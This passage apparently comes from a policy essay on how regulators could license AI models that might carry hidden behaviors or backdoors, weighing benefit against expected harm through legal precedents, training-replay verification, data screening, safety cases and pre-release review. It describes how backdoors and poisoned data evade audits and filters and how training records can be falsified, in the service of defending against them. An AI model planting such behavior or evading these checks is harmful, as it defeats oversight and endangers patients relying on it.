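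Suppose the regulator has to prove that the model has a hidden behavior. No feasible test can show that a model has an undetectable backdoor, so the regulator would lose every such case. It would often lose cases over detectable behavior too. In the earlier example, a failed audit raised the probability of hidden behavior from 2% to only about 20%, well short of "more likely than not." A second failed audit, with blind spots independent of the first's, would raise it to about 75%, which meets that standard.

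### Comparing the benefit with the expected harm

The regulator can instead ask for proof that the expected harm in this use is acceptable. Let B be the benefit of permitting the use, p the probability that the model has a hidden behavior, and H the harm to expect if it does, measured in the same units as B. Refusing permission brings neither the benefit nor the harm. The regulator should therefore permit the use if

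B > p × H,

or equivalently if p is below B/H.

Suppose the benefit is 10 and the harm is 5,000. The threshold is then 10/5,000, or 0.2%. After a clean audit, the regulator's suspicion is 0.85%, so the expected harm is 42.5 and the regulator refuses.

Now suppose the hospital adds two safeguards. An ordinary program rejects any dose outside a fixed range, and a doctor has to approve each recommendation. If these cap the harm at 500, the threshold rises to 2% and the expected harm falls to 4.25. The regulator then permits the use, although nobody has learned anything new about the model.

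The safeguards can be worth having even if they are slow and imperfect. If the doctors' checks took so much time that the benefit fell from 10 to 6, it would still exceed 4.25. If the benefit stayed at 10 but the safeguards failed 15% of the time and let through the full harm of 5,000, the expected harm would be just under 10, still less than the benefit. But the safeguards can't depend on the model behaving as intended. A second copy of the model used to check the first copy's doses, for example, might have the same backdoor.

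A cap on harm also helps against undetectable backdoors, because it works whether or not anyone finds them. If the regulator is worried about such backdoors, its suspicion stays at 2% after a clean audit, and the expected harm with a cap of 500 is 10. Lowering the cap to 400 would reduce the expected harm to 8.

Under this rule, the standard of proof depends on the stakes. A threshold of 0.2% means the regulator must be 99.8% sure that the model has no hidden behavior, while a threshold of 2% means 98%. The supplier and the hospital know most about the benefit and the safeguards, so it makes sense for them to bear the burden of supporting those estimates, perhaps in a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

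### Objections to the rule

One objection is that the numbers are guesses, since nobody has measured how many models have hidden behavior and the supplier has every reason to exaggerate the benefit. But the rule doesn't always need exact figures. If harm is capped at 500, the regulator only has to decide whether the chance of hidden behavior is above or below 2%. The officials who started at 2% and 30% would still disagree after a clean audit, because the second would still put the chance at 15%, which makes the expected harm about 76. They would agree to permit the use if safeguards capped the harm at 60. When plausible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold and no safeguard can change that, whoever chooses the numbers decides the case, and the arithmetic can make a political choice look technical.

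Another objection is that some harms are too large to trade against ordinary benefits. Suppose a thousand hospitals use the same model, each with a benefit of 10 and a cap of 500. The total benefit is 10,000 and the expected harm is 4,250, so the rule gives the same answer as for one hospital. But a single backdoor could now do 500,000 of harm at once, and many people would object more strongly to that than to the same harm spread over many unrelated accidents. If the possible harm is ten million and the benefit is still 10, the threshold for suspicion falls to one in a million. No existing audit or set of training records could justify a suspicion that low, so the rule would again require proof of absence. A regulator who accepts this objection could set a ceiling on worst-case harm and refuse any use that might exceed it, whatever the expected benefit.

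The people who benefit may also differ from the people at risk. Suppose the benefit of 10 is spread evenly over the hospital's patients, but the feared backdoor underdoses only a tenth of them, who share a demographic marker. Those patients get 1 of the benefit and bear all 4.25 of the expected harm, so the use fails the test for them even though it passes for the hospital as a whole. A regulator could apply the rule to each group separately, which would lower the threshold for this group to 1/500, or 0.2%, and the regulator would then refuse the use.

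### The Delaney Clause

Until 1958, the FDA had to show that a food was unsafe, according to *Food Additive Safety Laws* from EXTOXNET, a toxicology information service run by American universities. Congress then made manufacturers prove that a new additive was safe before selling it. "Safe" meant reasonably, but not absolutely, certain to cause no harm. The legal scholar Richard Merrill notes that officials could give no weight to an additive's economic benefits. The expected-harm rule, by contrast, weighs benefits against harm.

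The same law contained a stricter provision, the Delaney Clause. It forbids the FDA to treat an additive as safe once appropriate tests have found that it causes cancer in people or animals. Manufacturers don't have to prove that an additive could never cause cancer. But after a positive finding, the size of the risk no longer matters. An additive that causes tumors in rats at enormous doses is illegal even if the risk to people is one in a billion.

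Congress later made an exception for drugs in animal feed, including DES, a synthetic hormone. Farmers may use a carcinogenic drug if it doesn't harm the animals and leaves no residue in the meat. According to the Medical and Public Health Law Site, meat counts as free of residue if a government-approved method finds none. Nobody can prove that meat doesn't contain a single molecule of a drug, but any competent laboratory can show that it passes the approved test. Regulators could do the same for AI by licensing every model that passes an approved audit. The license would be only as reliable as the audit, and every undetectable backdoor would get through.

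As laboratories tested more chemicals and detected smaller traces, the clause came to cover more products. *Regulation of Cancer-Causing Food Additives* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, considered whether the clause needed changing. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to make an exception for four pesticides whose risk it considered trivial, but in *Les v. Reilly* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1992) a federal appeals court held that the clause allowed no such exception.

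In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and instead required a reasonable certainty that they would cause no harm. The clause still applies to other additives, although several newspapers reported that Congress had repealed it. In 2018 the FDA had to withdraw its approval of several synthetic flavorings because they had caused cancer in animals. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Food Additive Reform* quotes the FDA's view that their use was "safe for human consumption."

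A Delaney Clause for AI would ban any model in which an examiner had found hidden behavior, even harmless behavior such as the goblins in OpenAI's models.

### Benzene and the meaning of "safe"

Benzene, a chemical found in gasoline and many solvents, causes leukemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had not found that exposure at 10 parts per million had caused leukemia in anyone. Its policy was to presume that no level of a carcinogen is safe unless someone clearly proves otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court said this policy relied on there being "no evidence that there was not some risk, however small." A regulator who rejects an AI model because nobody can prove it has no hidden behavior is reasoning the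 same way.

The court struck down the new limit by five votes to four, though the five didn't agree on the reasons. Four of them held that a safe workplace need not be free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without considering either unsafe. Before tightening the limit, OSHA had to find that the existing one left workers facing a significant risk. It couldn't instead make industry prove that a safe level existed. The four justices also pointed out that workplaces contain thousands of known or suspected carcinogens, so OSHA's theory would let it impose enormous costs for little or no benefit.

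Three of the four also put the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million posed a significant risk. A risk could be significant even if the harm itself was unlikely. The justices suggested that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor, but that a one-in-a-billion chance from drinking chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant. By this reasoning, the hospital's regulator would have to show that the risk from a backdoor is probably significant, but not that the model probably has one.

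OSHA might have been able to meet that standard. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that comes to roughly one death for every 2,000 workers, which isn't far from the justices' example of one in a thousand. But OSHA rejected the estimate and said it had to choose the most protective level because no level was safe. The justices did not say whether the evidence could have supported a finding of significant risk.

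The three justices allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them. OSHA didn't need scientific certainty or have to wait for deaths. The justices also noted that OSHA could require medical tests for workers exposed below the limit, and lower the limit if the results showed it was too high. A regulator who licenses a model could similarly require the hospital to monitor it.

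Justice Powell, who joined much of the opinion, would also have required the costs to be in reasonable proportion to the expected benefits. The next year, in a case about cotton dust, the U.S. Supreme Court held that OSHA didn't have to weigh costs against benefits. American workplace law therefore requires a significant risk, but not the full comparison in the expected-harm rule.

### Theoretical uncertainty in *EC–Hormones*

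The European Community banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. It argued that nobody had scientifically shown the hormones to be absolutely safe, according to *Selling Science under the SPS Agreement* (Carter, 2015). The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members have agreed to base food-safety measures on risk assessments.

In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that science cannot establish with absolute certainty that a substance will never harm anyone. It held that this "theoretical uncertainty" is not the kind of risk that governments are supposed to assess. Otherwise, a government could use it to justify banning any food.

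The ruling still left governments a lot of freedom. They could choose their own level of protection, and the Appellate Body refused to require a minimum level of risk. They could rely on a minority of qualified scientists, especially when lives were at stake. The burden of proof also fell first on the countries challenging the ban. The WTO panel had put it on the Europeans because their ban was stricter than international standards, and the Appellate Body reversed this. But it found that the United States and Canada had made a sufficient case anyway.

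The European Union's ban on hormone-treated meat failed because the evidence was too general. Some studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer, but they didn't examine the residues left in meat when farmers used the hormones to promote growth. Studies of those residues had concluded that five of the six hormones were safe if farmers followed good practice, and there was almost no evidence about the sixth. One expert estimated that about one woman in a million would get breast cancer from eating the meat. The Appellate Body calculated that this could mean up to 371 people in the European Union, but it gave the estimate little weight because it didn't come from research on such residues.

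The proofs that undetectable backdoors are possible are general in the same way, since they don't show how likely the hospital's supplier is to have planted one. By the WTO's reasoning, a government that wanted to ban this supplier's model would have to connect the general danger to that model.

The Europeans also argued that farmers might misuse the hormones and that inspectors might not catch them. The panel had excluded such risks from the assessment, but the Appellate Body disagreed, saying that governments may consider harm "in the real world where people live and work and die," including harm from people who break the rules. The Europeans lost on this point only because they had never assessed how likely misuse was or what harm it would do. For AI, this supports counting sabotage as a real risk, provided that the government seriously tries to estimate it.

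### Zero risk and hypothetical risk in *Pfizer*

In December 1998 the European Union banned four antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to speed growth. Scientists had worried since the 1970s that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to people, making important medicines useless. Nobody had proved the link. The EU's own scientific committee found too little evidence that one of the drugs, virginiamycin, posed a risk, and didn't recommend a ban. Pfizer, the only producer of virginiamycin, sued, arguing that the EU had taken an unrealistic "zero risk" approach and acted for political reasons.

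The Court of First Instance upheld the ban in 2002. The court's press release, which appears in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals* (2002), describes its version of the precautionary principle. Governments can act before anyone has proved that the harm is real or how serious it would be, but they can't act on mere conjecture or aim for zero risk.

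*Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), a companion judgment of the same day, permits a ban only when the available scientific data adequately support the existence of the risk, though they need not prove it. Experts should assess how likely and how severe the harm would be, and politicians then decide how much risk society will accept. Politicians can consider whether the harm would be reversible and whether it might be delayed. They can depart from the experts' advice, as they did over virginiamycin, but only after carefully and impartially examining the evidence, including the experts' reasons.

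The two rulings applied different laws, so the different outcomes don't mean the courts disagreed. The evidence also differed. Most of the studies the Europeans cited on hormones had found the use in question safe. With antibiotics, there was a plausible route from farm to patient, and bodies including the World Health Organization had recommended ending the practice. The feed additives also made animals grow faster, while the possible harm was losing treatments for dangerous diseases. That comparison favors a ban even if the probability of harm is fairly low.

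Later EU rulings apply the point about zero risk to lifting restrictions as well as imposing them. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Case Law* reports that authorities can't require proof that no risk exists before they withdraw or relax a protective measure, because such proof is practically impossible. If the same principle applied to AI, a government couldn't keep a model off the market indefinitely just because its developer had failed to prove that it had no hidden behavior.

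### Where the analogy with chemicals fails

If benzene causes leukemia at a certain dose, a large and careful study at that dose will probably reveal it, so a series of negative studies is good evidence that the risk is small. Clean tests of a model are much weaker evidence of safety when an attacker has deliberately chosen the trigger for a hidden behavior so that tests will miss it.

The law on chemicals is often based on the assumption that the evidence will improve. The WTO agreement lets governments impose provisional restrictions when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but they must look for more information and review the restriction within a reasonable time. A government that provisionally bans a model because it might have an undetectable backdoor could test the model for years and be no better informed about whether the backdoor exists.

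Specific evidence is also harder to get for AI. In *EC–Hormones*, the Europeans could have studied residues in meat, but no comparable study of a model would reveal an undetectable backdoor. If judges required test results, governments would lose every case about such backdoors, but if the mere possibility of a backdoor were enough, governments could ban any model they liked. The specific evidence would therefore have to concern motive, opportunity and the training records. Misuse of hormones is the closest precedent, since a farmer who breaks the rules may try to hide it, but an inspector can still test the meat.

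Limiting exposure also works differently for chemicals and AI models. Cutting benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1 should lower the risk to every worker, but cutting the number of requests a hospital sends to a model does much less against a deliberate attacker, who may need only one request containing the trigger. The hospital gets more protection by limiting what the model's answers can do, as it did with the program that rejects extreme doses.

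## What developers can show in place of absence

Developers can document where a large language model came from, let outsiders check its training, and limit the damage it could do, though they can't prove that it has no hidden behavior. In the expected-harm rule, good records and checked training lower p, the probability of hidden behavior, while limits on use lower H, the harm if such behavior exists. Outsiders can already verify every training step of a small language model, at about five times the usual cost of training. For a large model, the same check would rule out the known kinds of undetectable backdoor, but not poisoned data or behavior that nobody planted.

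### Two suspected backdoors in cryptography

In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves, which computers use to sign messages and agree on secret keys. A hash function, which scrambles its input irreversibly, turned a long number called a seed into part of each curve's equation. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without saying where it got them. Nobody could start from a weak curve and work back to a seed, but the NSA could have tried seed after seed until it found a curve with a weakness that only it could exploit. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes a technique that would have used 70 bits of freedom in choosing the seed, or about 10<sup>21</sup> possibilities, to reach a hypothetical class of weak curves.

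Studying the curves couldn't settle whether they had a backdoor. Cryptographers found no such weakness in about 25 years, which made one less plausible, but they might have missed a weakness that the NSA knew about. The best available story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds by hashing a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise, but nobody could find a sentence that produced them.

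Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) traced the ECDSA curve seeds to an ordinary random number generator that the NSA had started from a computer's clock. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, traces to a clock time of 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997. Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the seeds' origin, wrote a separate program that reproduced the published seeds.

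The NSA could still have picked a convenient moment, but choosing any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 usable candidates after that, would have given it only about 30 bits of freedom, or a billion options. If finding a weak curve takes around 2<sup>70</sup> attempts, a billion attempts would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. Valsorda allowed for 16 candidates because the NSA skipped about as many of the generator's valid seeds as it used, and nobody knows why.

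This shows that nobody chose the curves for a rare weakness, but it doesn't show that they have no weakness. The flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December might still affect them.

The suspicion was justified in the case of Dual EC DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST also made a standard. The generator used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, and anyone who knew a secret number linking them could predict its output. Cryptographers pointed out in 2007 that whoever chose the points might know that number, but they couldn't tell from the points whether anyone did. Bernstein and Lange (2016), in *Failures in NIST's ECC standards*, recount that news reports in September 2013 revealed a $250-million-a-year NSA program that included inserting vulnerabilities into systems, and named Dual EC as an example. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, cites that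 backdoor as a reason people were right to wonder about the curves.

Evidence about where the numbers came from settled both disputes. Distrusting every unexplained number from the NSA would have been right for Dual EC but wrong for the curves. The NSA could have prevented that mistake in 2000 by publishing how it generated the curves.

### Records of data, code, randomness and people

A model's equivalent of the recipe is its full training history. Banerjee and Aarne list what developers might record at every step, including the weights before and after, the batch of data, the settings and the random seeds. They warn that storage would become a bottleneck. For a model with 7 billion weights, one snapshot of the weights and the training software's working numbers takes roughly 100 gigabytes, so saving one at each of 100,000 steps would take about 10 petabytes.

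Developers can avoid most of this by saving a full snapshot about every hundred steps and keeping only a hash of each step in between. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. A developer who publishes the hashes can't quietly rewrite the record later.

Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to log the source and date of each web page, every filter they apply, and which model wrote any synthetic text. More than one person should have to approve a change to the data or the release of a model. These measures slow staff down, but they make it harder for an employee acting alone to plant hidden behavior. They offer less protection against an executive who can tell several people to approve a change. Knowing which website a document came from also doesn't reveal whether it has been poisoned.

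Sealed records are also useful after an incident. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a scheme in which the developer commits to its data and weights in advance, so that auditors can later query them and get provably correct answers. After a wrong dose, an investigator could ask whether a suspicious phrase occurred in the training data.

The hospital's supplier has a more basic problem. It fine-tuned a free model from a public repository, so its own records, however good, begin with that download.

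### Checking the training itself

Records are much stronger evidence if an outsider can rerun the training and get the same model. Normally they can't, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result, and different chips add in different orders. An auditor who ends up with slightly different weights can't tell whether rounding or tampering caused the difference.

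Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, solved this for a language model with 1.6 billion weights by fixing the order of every operation. Anyone can replay any step of its main training on ordinary consumer hardware and check that the result matches the published one exactly. One such machine couldn't replay the whole run, so the researchers rely on many volunteers to check different steps. Training took 29.5 days on 48 data-center chips, running at about a fifth of the normal speed. The model was trained on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model and scored lower on benchmarks.

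All the random numbers in this run follow from one published seed, so the trainer couldn't have tampered with them as in the 2022 white-box backdoor. The trainer could still choose the seed, as the NSA could choose its starting time. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the developer to seal the data and code first and then take the seed from a public source of random numbers.

Checking a random sample of training steps takes less computation than checking them all. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) reran 1% of the steps and kept a signed record of the rest, which lengthened training by at most 19% for models of up to 2 billion weights. They almost always detected undeclared data when there was enough of it to poison a model. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps and falsified the reports of three. Their auditor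 drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven it checked, and caught a false report in the eighth. The training took about six minutes and the audit about two and a half.

Checking a sample of steps can easily miss a developer who cheats only once. An auditor who checks ten random steps out of 200 has a 5% chance of finding a false step if there is only one, and a 41% chance of finding at least one if there are ten. Xia and colleagues tried checking odd-looking steps more often. This cut the audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests, but raised it by 38% in a third, where the cheating didn't look odd. A regulator worried about one secret change to the weights would need someone to check every step.

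Replay also requires the developer to show its data and weights to the auditor. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because it lets the auditor verify that a calculation is correct without seeing its inputs. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 3 to 13 billion weights takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A modest run of 1,000 steps would take one to three days to prove on a single chip.

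Researchers disagree about whether zero-knowledge proofs of training can work for the largest models. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that they can. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider proving the full training too computationally demanding and prove test results instead. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then picks the tests, and the developer proves how that exact model scored. This stops a developer from substituting a better-behaved model or tuning the model to the tests, but it doesn't detect a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the tests.

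Verifying the whole training run would rule out more. Every known undetectable backdoor requires control over the training process or the finished weights, and a full replay from a fair seed would expose that tampering. Audits have at least some chance of finding the remaining backdoors, which are planted through the data alone.

Replay can't show that the declared data was harmless. An exact replay of OpenAI's training, for example, would have produced the goblins again. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful declared data from their audit, and Donaghy and colleagues say their method lets an auditor know what could have caused biases but doesn't remove them.

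### Forged records

Developers can forge some provenance records, so relying on those records only moves trust from the model to the paperwork. If a log lists two people as having approved a release, for example, a regulator has to trust whoever wrote it. Sealing the log prevents later changes, but the entry could have been false when it was written.

In the earlier example, 90% of honest suppliers and 30% of dishonest ones could produce complete records, so having them lowered the estimated probability of tampering from 2% to about 0.7%. If 90% of dishonest suppliers could forge complete records, the probability would stay at 2%. If replay reduced that share to 1%, the probability would fall to about 0.02%.

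A record is much harder to forge if it will be replayed, because the false record must lead, step by step, to the exact weights the developer released. For example, NIST published the elliptic-curve seeds in 2000, and nobody could now invent a starting time that reproduces them. The match must be exact, however. Some earlier schemes accepted approximate matches, and Xia and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker can hide small changes within the tolerance.

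Outsiders can also collect some of the evidence themselves. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording the traffic on a data center's network and checking random samples of it on isolated computers. The developer's records would then have to match evidence it doesn't control.

Someone still has to trust the recording equipment, the chips and the auditor. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't alter a small program running on the trainer's own machine, and Xia and colleagues assume that the auditor isn't colluding with the developer. Shifting trust to these things is still worthwhile if they are easier to check than the model. Rival parties can read a short program that compares hashes, but not 7 billion weights. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which the parties could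 inspect the checking code, an approach meant to protect each side's secrets.

### Screening and treatment

A developer can show that it screened its training data, and can measure how well the screening works by planting known poisoned text and counting how much gets through. Banerjee and Aarne recommend such tests, but they estimate that an attacker could defeat even a filter that catches 99% of poisoned text with about 29 million poisoned tokens, only 0.000029% of the training text they assume. A stricter filter throws away more harmless text and makes the model less capable.

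Planted samples test the filter only against poison that resembles them. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, which gets past defenders even when they know what behavior the attacker wants. Even without such an attack, the screener that Lamerton and Roger tested probably missed more than half of the poison. Screening is also unlikely to catch an accident like the goblins, which didn't start with a malicious document.

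For a simple dose calculator, but not for a language model, a supplier could instead offer the correction procedure of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues. The supplier would have to show that the procedure's assumptions hold for the drug in question, and the hospital would have to run the calculator many times for each patient.

### Limits on use, and insurance

Banerjee and Aarne group the ways to limit a deployed model into monitoring, restricted autonomy and isolation. The hospital could let the model see only the record it is working on and write only a draft, with no connection to the pharmacy or the internet. Each limit makes the model less useful, because a doctor has to do whatever the model can't.

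The hospital can test a safeguard directly, which it can't do for the absence of a backdoor. It can slip wrong recommendations into the doctors' queue and count how many they catch. The use in the earlier example was still acceptable if the safeguards failed 15% of the time, so a test in which doctors missed 20 of 200 planted errors would be encouraging. But the planted errors have to be as subtle as an attacker's. If the permitted range for a drug is 5 to 20 milligrams, a backdoor can recommend 5 to a patient who needs 15, and the program that rejects extreme doses won't block it.

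Banerjee and Aarne also suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check each other's work. An insider at one company can't plant a backdoor in another company's model. The check is weaker against poisoned data on the public web, because both companies may have trained on it, and it fails if both models were built from the same free model.

Insurance shows only that someone has promised to pay for the harm, but its price can be informative because an insurer that underestimates the risk loses money. If the regulator puts the chance of hidden behavior at 2% and the harm is capped at 500, the expected cost is 10, so an insurer that agreed with those figures would charge more than 10. If an insurer offered full cover for 3, the regulator could ask what the insurer knew about the supplier.

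But insurers usually rely on past claims, and hidden behavior has produced almost none. A single backdoor could also lead to claims from a thousand hospitals at once, and an insurer that planned for unrelated accidents might be unable to pay them. Policies commonly exclude harm the policyholder causes on purpose, so a supplier's policy might not cover a backdoor the supplier planted itself. Making suppliers legally liable gives them a reason to take the other precautions, but only up to the amount they could pay.

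### Putting the claims together in a safety case

None of these claims is enough alone, so a supplier needs a way to show how they fit together. British nuclear regulation introduced the safety case for this purpose in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The owner of a safety case keeps it up to date for as long as the system runs. For the hospital, the top claim could be that drafting treatment recommendations on these wards, with these safeguards, brings more benefit than expected harm from hidden behavior. An outline might look like this:

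| Step | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model in use is the one the auditors examined | Regular comparison of hashes | Someone changes the model's standing instructions instead of its weights |
| 2. Nobody secretly altered the training | Sealed records, replayed steps, a publicly drawn seed | The supplier started from a downloaded model without such records |
| 3. The declared training didn't produce a dangerous hidden behavior (**weakest step**) | Data screening with a measured miss rate; audits of the model | Poison made to pass the filter; behavior that nobody planted |
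| 4. If the model misbehaves, the harm stays under the cap | Dose limits; doctors' approval, tested with planted errors | Wrong doses inside the permitted range |
| 5. Staff would notice and stop using the model | Monitoring of results for different groups of patients | Effects too small or too rare to notice |

Safety engineers call the entries in the last column defeaters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked example for an imaginary company, RobotCorp. The example lists its defeaters and marks the ones nobody has answered. One unanswered defeater is about the top claim, which sets a target of 1 in 10,000 without deriving the figure. A regulator can use unanswered defeaters to see where to ask for more, though they don't mean the case fails.

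The supplier could fix step 2 by switching to a base model with verifiable training. Step 3 is weaker because better paperwork can't fix it. It depends on detection rates that researchers measured on planted behaviors, and on a starting suspicion of 2% that nobody can derive. The supplier should state both dependencies openly, as RobotCorp's case does with its target.

How much step 3 matters depends on step 4. If the cap were below the benefit of 10, the use would pass even if the model certainly had a hidden behavior. A model that only suggests appointment times might meet that condition, but one that recommends drug doses probably can't, so its supplier has to defend step 3, the weakest step.

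## Precautionary rules and licensing before release

A precautionary regime can deal with hidden behavior if it licenses one version of a model for stated uses and limits the damage that version could do. Requiring developers to show that a model has no hidden behavior would ban every large language model, because no test can show this. Since 2023, China has required an assessment and registration before public release. The US review is voluntary, but in June 2026 the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models for more than two weeks.

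### Weak and strong precaution

The weak form of the precautionary principle is that uncertainty does not justify inaction. In the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments agreed not to use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. This form of the principle doesn't specify which measures a regulator should take.

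The strong form of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until someone shows that it is safe. In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and activists moved toward this position in the Wingspread Statement, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

The usual arguments for precaution apply well to hidden behavior. The harm could be sudden, because a backdoored model works normally until the trigger appears, and widespread, because every hospital running the same weights has the same backdoor. Some of it would be permanent, since nobody can undo a fatal dose or recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The developer also knows far more than anyone else about the model's training, and needing permission before release gives it a reason to share that knowledge.

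### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precaution itself. Refusing the hospital's model could hurt patients if tired doctors make dosing errors that the model would have caught, and nobody can prove that this won't happen. A regulator who applied the strong form consistently could therefore neither license the model nor refuse it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks, often the new or vivid ones.

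A precautionary rule can block defensive work, as the export controls of June 2026 did. Officials wanted to keep hacking abilities away from attackers. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had given one of the two restricted models, Mythos 5, only to selected partners for defensive security work, and those partners lost access.

One reply is to keep the principle for catastrophic or irreversible harms, and Sunstein accepts versions of this. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues that decision-makers should choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only when they lack reliable probabilities, would lose little by giving up the possible gains, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. The hospital's regulator has no reliable probability of hidden behavior, but patients could lose a lot if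 the hospital gave up a useful model, so Gardiner's rule gives little support for refusing it. The rule would apply better to a model that offered a power company slightly lower costs in return for control of the grid.

This reply needs a test of plausibility, because an imaginative enough critic can connect almost any activity to a catastrophe. The EU court in *Pfizer* set such a test by ruling out action based on mere conjecture. Withholding the model could also lead to catastrophe, for example if the power company needs it to stop cyberattacks.

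Another reply is to require precautions to be proportionate. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel rejects any version of the principle that would also forbid the precaution it recommends. Among the remaining precautions, he prefers the one that sacrifices the least. In the hospital example, dose limits and doctors' approval cut the expected harm from 42.5 to 4.25 and kept the benefit of 10. Refusal would remove the remaining 4.25 of harm but lose the whole benefit, so the safeguards are more proportionate.

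Delaying a release is also a precaution, and it helps most when someone can use the time to learn something. A month is enough to run several audits and test the safeguards, but auditors could not find an undetectable backdoor however long the delay.

### How a license could work

The hospital's supplier would submit a safety case for the stated use, a hash that identifies the exact weights, the training records, the results of earlier audits, and tests of the safeguards. The examiners would also need the model itself, preferably both with and without its safeguards. Agreements that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 already allow developers to supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security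 testing* (2026). A regulator can learn from such tests how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed, but much less about whether it has a backdoor.

CAISI is a government laboratory, but a regulator could also rely on private auditors. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

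Auditors whom the developer chooses and pays have a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings, the reports became more accurate and the factories polluted less. An AI regulator could copy all three measures, although rechecking is harder when the second auditor misses the same problems as the first.

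The license would let the hospital use only the licensed version, only for drafting recommendations, and only with the dose limits and doctors' approval in place. It would also require the hospital to keep logs, report incidents and regularly plant test errors in the doctors' queue. Keeping logs has drawbacks, however. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this as carrying "real costs for us with customers." A hospital would have to protect the patient records in its logs for as long as it kept them.

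A regulator should be able to suspend the license if doctors start missing too many planted errors, or if someone finds a dangerous hidden behavior in the same model elsewhere. The regulator should explain why it suspended the license and what would end the suspension. If the safeguards fail for only one drug, the suspension can be limited to using the model for that drug.

The license would also expire after perhaps two years, so that examiners could apply newer audits. Any change to the weights would need a new review. This would slow repairs, so a regulator might allow urgent fixes under tighter limits on use while the review continues.

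### What the license can honestly certify

An accurate license for the hospital's model would identify the weights and the permitted use. It would name the audit the model passed, give the date, and state that this audit finds 60% of planted test behaviors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. It would record the regulator's judgment that, with the listed safeguards, the benefit exceeds the expected harm. It would also state that nobody has ruled out hidden behavior in the model.

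Doctors may not read that last sentence and may take the license as proof that the model is safe. In the earlier example, the use was just acceptable if the safeguards failed 15% of the time, because the expected harm was slightly under the benefit of 10. Suppose the doctors now check the model's recommendations less carefully, and the failure rate doubles to 30%. A hidden behavior does 500 of harm when the safeguards work and 5,000 when they fail, so the average is now 1,850. With a 0.85% chance of hidden behavior, the expected harm rises to about 16, which exceeds the benefit and makes the use unacceptable. The regulator can guard against this by making the planted-error tests a condition of the license and by not calling the model "certified safe."

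Developers may also train their models to pass the examination. A regulator can make this harder by keeping the test questions secret, and can still publish which models the rules cover and what counts as passing, since developers need to know both.

### China's pre-release assessment

China has the most developed system of this kind. It began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022, and its 2023 rules on generative AI added testing before public release. According to *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026), the developer asks the model thousands of questions on "sensitive" subjects such as subverting the state and age discrimination, and at least 90% of the answers must be "correct." Developers must also screen their training data. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser,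 2026) reports that more than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025 and that products must display their filing numbers.

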